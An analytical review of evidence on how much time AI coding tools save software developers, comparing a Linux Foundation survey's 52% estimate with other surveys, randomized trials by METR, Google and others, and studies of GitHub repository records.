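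The questions also differed. METR's developers gave one overall factor for finished tasks, including work after review, whereas the Linux Foundation's respondents apparently gave two time estimates, both for writing code alone. A developer could be right that AI cut their writing time by 52% and still finish the task no sooner, if the saved time went into prompting and repairs that they did not count as writing.

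*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive results were most common when researchers relied on perceptions. Objective measurements and statistical tests produced considerably more neutral and negative results. Like the selection of respondents, this suggests that the true saving is below 52%, but these studies don't show how far below.

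### Other surveys of time saved

Developers elsewhere have given both much higher and much lower estimates, partly because researchers asked them about different things.

METR's survey ran from February to April 2026, shortly before the Linux Foundation's. It covered 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or 67% less time. METR also asked about the value of the work, for example how long respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The medians for three such questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, or 29% to 50% less time for the same value.

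METR had expected the gap between speed and value, because people do extra low-value tasks when AI makes them quick. The 52% is a speed estimate, so it is most comparable to the 67%. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks, so METR's sample may be no more representative than the Linux Foundation's.

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their productivity. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive on average. If their hours stayed the same, the same output would take 33% less time. However, most of the reported gain came from doing more work. They reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of work, and some spent considerably more time on tasks where they used Claude. They also said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not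 have been done without it.

Anthropic surveyed its own employees about its own product, and the answers were not anonymous. The company acknowledges that respondents may have inflated their gains. The figure deserves less weight than METR's because it comes from a vendor, although 50% is fairly modest beside METR's median of three times as fast.

Surveys about hours saved per week produce numbers that look far smaller. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports answers from 2,898 engineers at a single company that used GitHub Copilot, each of whom answered at least one question about satisfaction or time saved. Around 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, which is under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Yet 86% were satisfied with the tool, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with time saved (0.34). Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied though they reported saving just 30 minutes a week.

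In *Knowledge Activation* (2026), 40 active users of one AI tool for software development reported saving 2.6 hours a week on average. That is 6.5% of a 40-hour week, but the paper puts active coding at only about 4 to 12 hours a week, so it calculates a saving of roughly 20% to 60% of coding time. This range assumes that the 4 to 12 hours include the time saved. If they are the hours left after the saving, the original coding time was 6.6 to 14.6 hours and the reduction is between 18% and 39%.

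| Survey | What respondents estimated | Equivalent time reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation | Time to write code for a typical task | 52% of coding time |
| METR, speed | Median of 3 times as fast | 67% of time on tasks |
| METR, value | Medians of 1.4 to 2 times the value | 29% to 50% for equal value |
| Anthropic | 50% more productive | 33% for equal output |
| *Beyond the Commit* | Under 1 hour a week for about 60% of engineers | Under 2.5% of a 40-hour week |
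| *Knowledge Activation* | 2.6 hours a week | 6.5% of a 40-hour week, or 18% to 60% of coding time |

The weekly figures are more consistent with the 52% than they look. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study of 484 Microsoft developers who spent 11% of their week writing code, or 4.4 hours out of 40. Cutting 4.4 hours by 52% would save 2.3 hours a week, close to the 2.6 hours that its respondents reported. Most of the engineers in *Beyond the Commit* reported saving less than half of that, so they seem to have gained less than the Linux Foundation's respondents, unless they wrote much less code.

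Some surveys report the share of respondents who think AI saves them time, but not how much time it saves. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of respondents said AI had reduced their coding time and 14.5% said it had increased it.

Agreement between surveys is also weaker support than it seems, because respondents can share the same misperception. In METR's survey, respondents looking back to March 2025 estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been. That spring, developers in METR's trial similarly estimated that AI cut their time by 20%, which implies a speedup factor of 1.25, but their measured times were longer with AI.

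METR tried to check some of the most extreme answers to its survey. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well.

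## What controlled trials have measured

Survey respondents have to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI, but a randomized controlled trial measures that time by having other developers, or the same developers on other tasks, work without it. The trial assigns AI to developers or tasks at random, so skill and enthusiasm should be about equal with and without AI, and a difference in average time probably comes from the AI.

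Comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't can give a very different answer from a randomized trial. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, picked at random, two months of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that this group began 14% more empirical projects over six months than a control group, but submitted or posted no more papers. Researchers who had already chosen to use agents, however, produced more research than those who hadn't. That difference may partly be because productive researchers try new tools early, though six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

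Results from randomized trials don't necessarily generalize. A trial of 2022 autocomplete can't show what a 2026 agent does, and a one-hour exercise can't show whether the code causes trouble a month later. Some trials measure how long a task takes, while others measure how much work developers finish, which also depends on meetings, reviews and what they do with any hours saved. The control group may also use AI. In Anthropic's trial, 25% of the control group used AI for data cleaning, compared with 34% of those who got Claude Code, so the trial compared more AI use with less.

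In small trials, the two groups can also differ by chance. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers a warm-up exercise without AI before half of them got an AI assistant for the main tasks. The half that would later get the assistant took 6.5 minutes on the warm-up, and the other half took 8 minutes. This 19% difference, with no AI involved, is about as large as most of the AI effects in the trials below.

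### METR's follow-up with open source developers

METR's second trial is the most relevant to the Linux Foundation's survey because it again had open source developers work on their own projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that it began in August 2025, as developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the 16 developers from the first trial returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

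METR used largely the same method as in the first trial but collected more than 800 tasks, over three times as many, from 143 code repositories.

With AI allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on their own these results don't prove that AI saved any time. The largest reduction in either interval, 38%, is also well below 52%.

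For the returning developers, this is a big change from the 19% slowdown in the first trial. Taken at face value, the two results mean that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it in early 2025 and 82 minutes by the end of the year. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large shift, but some of it may have come from the six developers who didn't return, or from a different mix of tasks. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the effect of recent models slightly more strongly, as "material acceleration".

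The new developers worked on smaller and younger projects, yet they apparently gained less from AI than the returning developers. After the first trial, the opposite seemed likely, because AI appeared to offer little to people who knew a huge, old project very well. The difference could easily be chance, since the new developers' interval lies entirely inside the returning developers' interval, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on familiarity to explain the results.

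### Developers who won't work without AI

METR distrusts these numbers mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

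A few tasks like that can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and AI saves 18% on each. The developer also has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 18.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 18%.

So METR's results don't rule out a true saving of around 52%. But in this example the missing task accounts for fully half of the developer's hours. METR thinks that these selection effects involved only a minority of developers and tasks. That limits the error, though much less if the missing tasks were unusually long.

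AI would probably have saved more time on the tasks the developers held back than on the rest, but less than the developers expected, because forecasts in the first trial were too optimistic but gave some idea of where AI would help.

Developers left some tasks unfinished after the tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If developers mostly abandon hard tasks, the finished tasks without AI will be the easier ones, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

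METR paid less in the later trial than the $150 an hour it had paid in the first, so some developers may have stayed away because of the money. It is unclear whether they would have gained more or less from AI than the rest.

METR found two other problems, which it considers less serious. Developers who ran agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some also produced different work with AI, such as more tests or documentation, so their times with and without AI were for slightly different jobs.

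Other researchers have had participants agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it. In a second pilot, about 25% still did after an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

Secret use of AI by the control group also shrinks the measured effect. If AI cuts a 100-minute task to 50 minutes and 30% of the control group use it, that group's average falls to 85 minutes. The measured saving would then be 41% instead of the true 50%.

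METR has considered shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. This would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but it would probably lead more people to refuse to take part, and it would give less precise results. METR also planned to rely more on other evidence, such as records of developers' activity and questionnaires like the one it ran in spring 2026.

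Another option is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 45% reduction. Nobody had to give up AI, so people had much less reason to refuse to take part. But such a trial can't show how much time either model saves compared with no AI.

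### Trials inside companies

Employers can run much larger trials, because they control which tools their staff get. The largest set of trials involved 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. Mert Demirer, one of the economists who analyzed the data, stressed to MIT Sloan that the companies had designed and run the trials themselves.

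In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) estimate that Copilot raised the number of pull requests its users completed per week by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. If hours stayed the same, developers spent 21% less time on each pull request, with a corresponding interval from about 6% to 32%.

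The trial estimate is for developers who used Copilot, and many who were offered it did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5% only after reminder emails months later. A simple comparison of developers with and without access would therefore have mostly compared people who weren't using Copilot in either group.

To get around this, Cui and colleagues in effect divide the difference in output between the groups by the difference in adoption. If an offer of Copilot raises adoption by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on the people who adopted it because of the offer is 10%/0.4, or 25%. This works if the offer doesn't change the output of people who ignore it. The division also magnifies chance differences between the groups, which is partly why a trial with thousands of developers still has such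 a wide interval.

The separate results were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero. Microsoft's trial ended earlier than planned because developers in the control group started asking for Copilot. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs affected 42% of its participants. Including a rough estimate from that trial lowers the combined figure from 26% to 21%.

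Cui and colleagues also measured how developers' output changed once they adopted Copilot, without relying on the random assignment. Output rose by only 6%. Self-selection can therefore make an AI tool's benefit look smaller than a trial would suggest, as well as larger.

A count of pull requests could rise only because developers split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues think the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. At Microsoft, reviewers also became about 10% more likely to approve pull requests. At Accenture, though, the share of compile attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, so developers there may have been doing more trial and error.

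In the summer of 2024, Google timed 96 of its full-time engineers on a single task (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). Each engineer started with ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to build a service that logged messages from an invented product. The task ended when all the tests passed. Half of the engineers used three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and made edits from plain-language requests.

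Google's software recorded the time the engineers spent, so nobody had to estimate it. On average, the task took 96 minutes with AI and 114 minutes without, a saving of 16%. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and earlier use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated a saving of about 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. They describe developers as 21% faster with AI, but their formula gives a 21% reduction in time.

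The evidence that AI saved these engineers some time is moderate. The difference in unadjusted times was statistically significant, but the adjusted estimate narrowly missed significance. Google was also testing its own tools, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the results.

Google's 21%, the 21% implied by the Copilot trials and METR's 18% are strikingly close. Some of that is surely luck, since each estimate could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

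### The trial that came closest to 52%

In the best-known trial, by Peng and colleagues in 2023, Copilot cut the time needed to write a small web server by 55.8% (*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, 2026). This is also the trial result closest to the Linux Foundation's 52%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that this result, from a single two-hour exercise, was the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covered. The review also mentions a McKinsey study of more than 40 of the firm's own developers that found similar savings.

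Peng's result doesn't confirm the 52%, because the exercise suited AI unusually well. Developers started from nothing, so they had no old code to understand or avoid breaking. Simple web servers are also among the most common programs on the internet, so the public code used to train a model includes many of them. By contrast, the Linux Foundation's respondents described tasks that took more than four hours without AI, many of them presumably in existing projects.

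The 95 participants weren't typical professionals either. Peng and colleagues recruited them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. According to Paradis and colleagues, about 45% were self-employed and about half earned less than $10,000 a year.

Google's trial found a time saving of about 21%, compared with 56% in Peng's. Its designers had started with Peng's task and looked for one closer to their engineers' real work. Paradis and colleagues suspect that the difference in participants explains more of the gap than the difference between Copilot and Google's tools. The task could matter just as much, but all three changed at once, so comparing the trials can't show how much each contributed.

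### Unfamiliar code and experience

Shen and Tamkin recruited only people who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. This makes their trial a useful test of how much AI helps with unfamiliar work, where it might be expected to help most. Participants had 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half could ask a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete solution.

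The group with AI was not significantly faster (p = 0.391). If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time. The same group then scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library, a statistically significant difference.

Many participants didn't use the assistant to save time. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it, and only 16 of the 25 whose recordings were available asked it for code. The four people who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes on average, while the four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors took 31. These groups are far too small to prove much, but the difference makes it plausible that a developer who delegates the whole job to an agent saves more time than the trial averages suggest.

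The time limit may also have hidden part of the saving. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task after 35 minutes, while everyone with AI finished. It is not known how much longer the four would have needed.

An earlier pilot with 20 people shows how much such results depend on the exact task. Participants with AI were significantly faster, but the researchers saw in the recordings that those without it were getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. They added a few hints to the instructions for the main trial, and the clear advantage disappeared. Much of the AI's benefit in the pilot may have come from answering questions that a short help page could have answered.

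The evidence on experience is mixed. In Cui and colleagues' data, less experienced developers gained more from Copilot, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports the same pattern in Peng's trial. Google's results tended in the opposite direction. AI cut the time by roughly 35% among engineers who coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 13% among the others, but neither that difference nor the difference by seniority was statistically significant.

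These results may conflict less than they seem to, because general skill can increase the benefit of AI while knowledge of a particular project can reduce it. Google's engineers were skilled enough to judge a suggestion quickly, but they had never seen the code they had to change, so they had plenty to look up. The developers in METR's first trial were also skilled, but they knew their projects well and had much less to look up. This explanation is a guess, and the new developers in METR's follow-up don't fit it very well. *One Developer Is All You Need* cites a review of 39 studies that does agree with it, finding that AI's effect depends on the type of task, the developer's experience and how well they know the code.

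### Older tools and newer ones

The Linux Foundation's respondents were describing the tools of spring 2026, but most of these trials tested much older ones. The large company trials predate agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of Claude Code's use on GitHub, claims that every study in the literature it reviews examined either code completion or chat. That is slightly too strong, because the developers in METR's first trial had an agent in their code editor.

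Trials published in 2026 did not always use recent models. Shen and Tamkin (January 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) reports a trial of a coding agent that ran on GPT-4.1, a model from the spring of 2025.

That trial still shows what changes when AI writes the code. Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe, within 50 minutes. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that would only help with syntax, in snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. The researchers used this chatbot because they thought a complete ban on AI would be hard to enforce.

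The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they showed considerably less understanding of their code when the researchers quizzed them. Among students using the chatbot, those who knew more about web development wrote better programs. Almost everyone using the agent did well, whatever their background. If that holds outside the classroom, agents could save the most time for newcomers who would otherwise struggle to produce working code.

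The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own program without the agent. Those who had used it before had better code to start from, but they did not do much better on the extension. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. So developers who save time with an agent on one task may lose some of it on the next, at least if they have to do that one without the agent. This loss would not show up in a trial that measures only the time until the code first works, or in a survey that covers only how long the code took to write.

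METR's November pilot suggests that a better model can make a large difference within a single generation of agents. But the task was to make a script run faster, and a model can measure its result and try again many times. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), an observational study, reports the finding in its title and argues that trials with assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Both findings could be right, since a stronger model may finish a well-defined task much sooner while other work still fills the developer's week.

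These results therefore shouldn't be chained together. Combining the 18% saving from METR's follow-up with a further 45% cut in the remaining time from newer models would give a total saving of 55%, which would seem to support the Linux Foundation's number. But the 45% figure comes from different people doing a very different task, and it measures an improvement over Opus 4.6, which the developers in the follow-up were not using in August 2025.

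### When AI could really save about 52%

| Trial | AI tools | Work | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot | A small web server from scratch | −56% | |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | Ordinary work at three companies | −21%, from 26% more pull requests | −32% to −6% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own, 2024 | One task in unfamiliar code | −21% | −40% to +3% |
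| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o chat | Two short tasks in a new library | No significant difference | |
| METR, first trial | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | Developers' own projects | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, returning developers | Any, from August 2025 | Developers' own projects | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, new developers | Any, from August 2025 | Developers' own projects | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Every interval in the table lies below a 52% saving. This is fairly strong evidence that the tools of 2022 to 2025 did not halve the time professional developers needed for their usual work, allowing for the tasks that METR's developers held back. It is weaker evidence against the 52% estimate, which covers only writing code and applies to newer tools.

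Writing code is only part of finishing a task, which can explain some of the gap. If writing takes up 40% of the work on a pull request, a 52% saving on the writing and none on anything else would cut the total by 21%, the same saving that Cui and colleagues' result implies. Nobody knows whether 40% is right for those developers. If the true share was 11%, as in the study of Microsoft developers' weeks mentioned earlier, even eliminating the writing would have raised output by only about 12%.

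This explanation fits Google's trial less well. Its engineers had no meetings or reviews, and the measured time included little besides searching, editing and testing code. If AI did cut their writing time by 52%, they must have spent well over half of the session on something other than writing code, or lost much of the gain checking and repairing what the AI wrote.

The kind of task probably matters more. A saving of half or more is quite believable for a small, self-contained program with an obvious test of success, especially if the developer hasn't written one like it before. In open source, that might be a converter for a new file format or a script that automates releases. AI agents in 2026 can do such jobs with little supervision, so the saving could well exceed the 56% that Peng and colleagues found with a much weaker tool.

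A 52% saving is much less plausible for a maintainer making a subtle change to code they have known for years. METR still has the best evidence on that kind of work, and its results went from a slowdown to a modest saving in less than a year. Agents may have improved enough since then to halve the time on this work too, but no trial has shown it. Developers who choose the tasks where AI helps most could reach 52% sooner, and after a few months of working that way, they would have good reason to call those tasks typical.

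## What repository records and telemetry show

Most trials follow a small number of people for a few hours or weeks. Code-hosting sites and employers have records of far more developers doing their ordinary work, which can span years and include telemetry, the activity that tools log automatically. But nobody assigned AI to these developers at random, so researchers have to work out afterwards who used it and estimate what those people would have produced without it.

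### What logs can count

GitHub stores the time of every commit, pull request, review and comment. A researcher can use these times to calculate how many changes a project merged in a given month, or how long each one waited for approval.

Repositories don't record how many hours developers work. A developer who makes ten commits in a day may have worked for two hours or twelve, and a pull request that stayed open for four days may have received twenty minutes of attention. Repository studies therefore measure throughput, which can be converted into time saved only if hours worked stay the same.

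Counts of commits and pull requests are also a poor guide to value, because a commit can fix a security hole or a typo. Agents make this problem worse because they can raise the counts without any person finishing a task sooner. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code.

*Evolving with AI* uses a finer measure, the number of characters developers typed. That number grew by an average of 587 per month among AI users and 75 among non-users. The study treats typing as a proxy for productivity, which is odd because AI tools are supposed to reduce typing. The difference probably shows that AI users were becoming more active, but it doesn't show why.

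### Comparisons without random assignment

The simplest method is to compare a project before and after it adopts AI, but the results can be misleading. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, looks at four projects that adopted the coding agent OpenHands. Their combined commits rose from 151 before adoption to 752 afterwards, and one project's commits immediately rose 103-fold. The paper warns against treating its simple before-and-after figures as effect sizes. People often adopt a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, and a project with almost no commits can easily multiply them.

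A better method, called difference-in-differences, adds projects that did not adopt AI. Suppose adopters go from 100 commits a month to 130 while similar projects without AI go from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is 130/115, or 13% more commits, instead of 30%. With many projects and months, researchers usually fit something like

log *Y* = *p* + *m* + β*A* + ε

where *Y* is a project's output in a given month, *p* is that project's usual level, *m* is whatever affected all projects that month, *A* is 1 once the project has adopted AI and 0 before, and ε is everything else. As in METR's first trial, the effect is e^β − 1.

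This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI. Researchers can check whether they did before adoption, but if a team wins a grant, hires two people and starts using AI in the same month, the estimated effect of AI will still include the effects of the grant and the new hires.

### Copilot in open source projects

*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, by Song, Agarwal and Wen, has the advantage of using GitHub's own figures for the share of each project's developers who used Copilot each month. The data cover 2021 and 2022. The researchers compared 4,491 projects where someone used Copilot with 3,146 where nobody did and developers worked in code editors that didn't support it.

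More than half of the 5.9% rise in merged pull requests came from additional developers. The number of developers whose work was merged rose by 3.4%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 2.1%. If each developer's hours stayed constant, the 2.1% gain means that each pull request took only about 2% less time. But a project counted as a Copilot project from the first month anyone used the tool, so many of the developers included in that average may never have used it.

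Pull requests also took 8% longer to merge and attracted 6.5% more comments. Core developers, who run the projects, completed more reviews than before. Song and colleagues checked this because core developers might have neglected reviewing to write more code themselves. The number of bug reports per merged pull request did not change significantly.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the same early version of Copilot and reached a less favorable conclusion. They could not see who used it, so they compared projects in the languages GitHub's preview officially supported (Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go) with projects in others, such as C++ and Java. The comparison covered the year before and the year after the preview's launch in June 2021. All 2,755 projects belonged to Microsoft, whose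 contributors probably had early access.

Projects in the supported languages gained about 4% more pull requests and 18% more added lines. Developers also made 2.4% more changes to pull requests after submitting them, which may mean the first versions were worse.

The changes were larger for individuals. Xu and colleagues defined core contributors as the quarter of contributors with the most commits before the launch. This group made 19% fewer commits afterwards and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. They conclude that Copilot helped newcomers write code and left experienced developers to check it.

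The extra reviewing probably can't explain most of that drop. Xu and colleagues calculate that each core contributor reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to take a very long time to displace that much work. Core contributors may have moved to other projects, or started combining their changes into fewer commits.

Some of the drop could also come from how the researchers chose the group. People picked for an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next, with or without Copilot, and the main equation has no term for a general slowdown among core contributors. Xu and colleagues also compared each quartile of contributors separately, which would remove this problem if busy developers in both sets of languages slow down equally.

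Song and colleagues found the opposite. Core developers' share of merged pull requests rose after their projects started using Copilot. The studies define core developers differently and count different things, so they could both be right. Xu and colleagues inferred Copilot use from a programming language, whereas Song and colleagues observed it, so the claim that AI cut experienced developers' output by a fifth needs better evidence.

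### Cursor and coding agents

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor, the AI code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. Developers can store Cursor settings files with their code, and the first appearance of such a file gives an approximate adoption date. The researchers found 806 projects with these files, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these projects with 1,380 others that had similar recent activity but no Cursor files. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so this is mostly evidence about small projects.

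In the first month after adoption, commits rose by 55% and added lines rose three- to fivefold. The increase in commits shrank to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was clearly above normal. Over the whole period, commits rose by an average of 2.6% (95% confidence interval: about −6% to 12%) and added lines by 29% (about 4% to 58%).

Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42% and stayed up. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%. Part of this came from having more code. In a separate model that included the size of each codebase, Cursor's own contribution to complexity was about 9%, and its effect on warnings was no longer significant.

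Messy code may have slowed the projects down again. He and colleagues found that higher complexity predicted less new code the following month, but complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the editor. Output remained higher in months when developers were still changing their Cursor settings, which fits this explanation, though people may change settings more in months when they are busy anyway.

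Agents released later seem to have had a larger effect on commits. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies a similar method to projects that adopted coding agents. Where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and added lines by 77%. Where developers already used an AI code editor, commits rose by 3% and added lines fell by 6%, but neither change was statistically significant. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) also reports increases of 28% to 38% where agents came first. The 38% increase was in projects with the least developed AI practices, which also had the largest drop in code quality.

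The 36% increase in commits would equal about 27% less time per commit if developers' hours and habits stayed the same. That assumption is shaky because an agent can split its work into many small commits and keep working while its user sleeps. The 3% estimates the benefit of adding an agent to existing AI tools, which can be small even if AI as a whole saves a lot of time. Many studies of recent tools have this problem, since developers on projects without visible AI use may still paste code from a chatbot.

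### Maintainers with free Copilot

When GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, it kept the tool free for maintainers of popular open source projects. It ranked projects by a secret formula and set a cutoff for free access. Maintainers just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, so a sudden difference in behavior at the cutoff probably comes from the free offer. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It doesn't require assuming that two groups would have followed the same trend, and maintainers could hardly have manipulated their ranking to qualify because they didn't know the cutoff.

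Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this cutoff in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* to study maintainers' public GitHub activity over two years. Coding included uploading commits, opening pull requests and starting new repositories, while project management included handling issues and reviewing other people's changes. Coding made up about 49% of all logged activity among eligible maintainers instead of 44%, an increase of 5.4 percentage points. Project management made up about 30% instead of 40%, a decrease of 10 points.

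These figures are shares of actions, so a review that takes an afternoon counts the same as a commit that takes a minute. The result doesn't mean that maintainers spent 10% less of their time on management.

Eligible maintainers also worked with fewer people and tried more new projects and programming languages. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that developers were asking Copilot for help they would otherwise have sought from each other. The shift was strongest in the third quarter after launch and later settled at roughly a quarter to a third of its peak.

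The size of the effects makes it hard to accept Boysel's statement, in GitHub's *Inside the research*, that the researchers could be certain the changes came only from access to Copilot. Eligibility raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot by only 6.1 percentage points, because GitHub didn't tell people they qualified. If the offer affected only those extra users, their coding share would have had to rise by 5.4/0.061, or about 88 points. It started at 44%, so it could not have risen by more than 56 points. The project management result is even less plausible, because a share of about 40% would have had to fall by more than 160 points. Even if the difference in Copilot use were twice as large, that share would have had to fall by about 80 points.

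Something else may therefore have differed at the cutoff, or GitHub's records may have missed a lot of Copilot use. The extra users could also have changed how their colleagues worked, but it is hard to see how so few people could have had such a large effect. Although the size of the shift is implausible, its direction is still plausible, because people have a reason to code more when coding gets easier.

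The study is also not fully independent of the companies that sell Copilot. GitHub supported it financially, one co-author worked at GitHub, and another worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Boysel's two methods

Boysel later led the Linux Foundation's survey. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the earlier study, is the Foundation's advising chief economist, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

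The cutoff study has a comparison group, so it can in principle show Copilot's effects. But it doesn't measure hours, and it covers only maintainers near the cutoff who used a code completion tool from 2022–2024. Its records also leave out work outside public GitHub. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 45.5% of Copilot use occurred in weeks when the developer had no public activity, presumably because they were working on private code.

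The survey could ask about hours, private thinking time and the agents of 2026, but it had no comparison group.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the survey, AI saved the most time on writing code and the least on discussing proposals, and in the cutoff study maintainers shifted from discussion towards code. But saving time on each task doesn't necessarily free any time overall. If code takes half as long to write and a maintainer writes twice as much in response, the hours spent coding stay the same.

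Boysel could learn more by combining the methods, asking maintainers on both sides of a cutoff like GitHub's how long their recent tasks took and comparing the two groups. The answers would still be self-reports, but no one would have to imagine working differently. By 2026, however, too many of the maintainers without a free offer would probably be using another AI tool.

### Finding AI-written code

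Developers rarely label AI-written code. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 established projects in early 2024 for places where developers said they had used ChatGPT or Copilot. They found 1,292 such admissions in 156 projects, about 1% of those searched, and 1,008 came from a single project. They describe generated code as "virtually impossible to distinguish" from handwritten code.

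Traces of AI-written code had become more common by 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports them in 17% of merged pull requests by the second quarter of that year. The paper calls this figure a minimum because many developers remove the traces or use tools that leave none.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, tried to detect AI use from the code itself. They collected Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) written by people, mostly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier on the pairs of human and AI functions that did the same job.

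Given one AI-written and one human-written function from its test data, the classifier would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. That is impressive, but real code is harder to classify because developers edit what AI gives them and newer models write differently. Daniotti and colleagues also ran a useful check on data from before AI coding tools. Developers whose code the classifier wrongly flagged as AI in those years were no more productive than others, so it wasn't just picking up the style of prolific programmers.

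*Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in 2026, compares each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI-written code. It covers 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. An earlier version, with data through 2024, put the rise at 2.4%.

Comparing each developer with themselves over time removes lasting differences in skill, but a developer might use more AI in a quarter because a new project has started. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that their design is not ideal for showing cause and effect. They also think classification errors make the estimate too low, because wrongly labeled code blurs the difference between heavy and light use.

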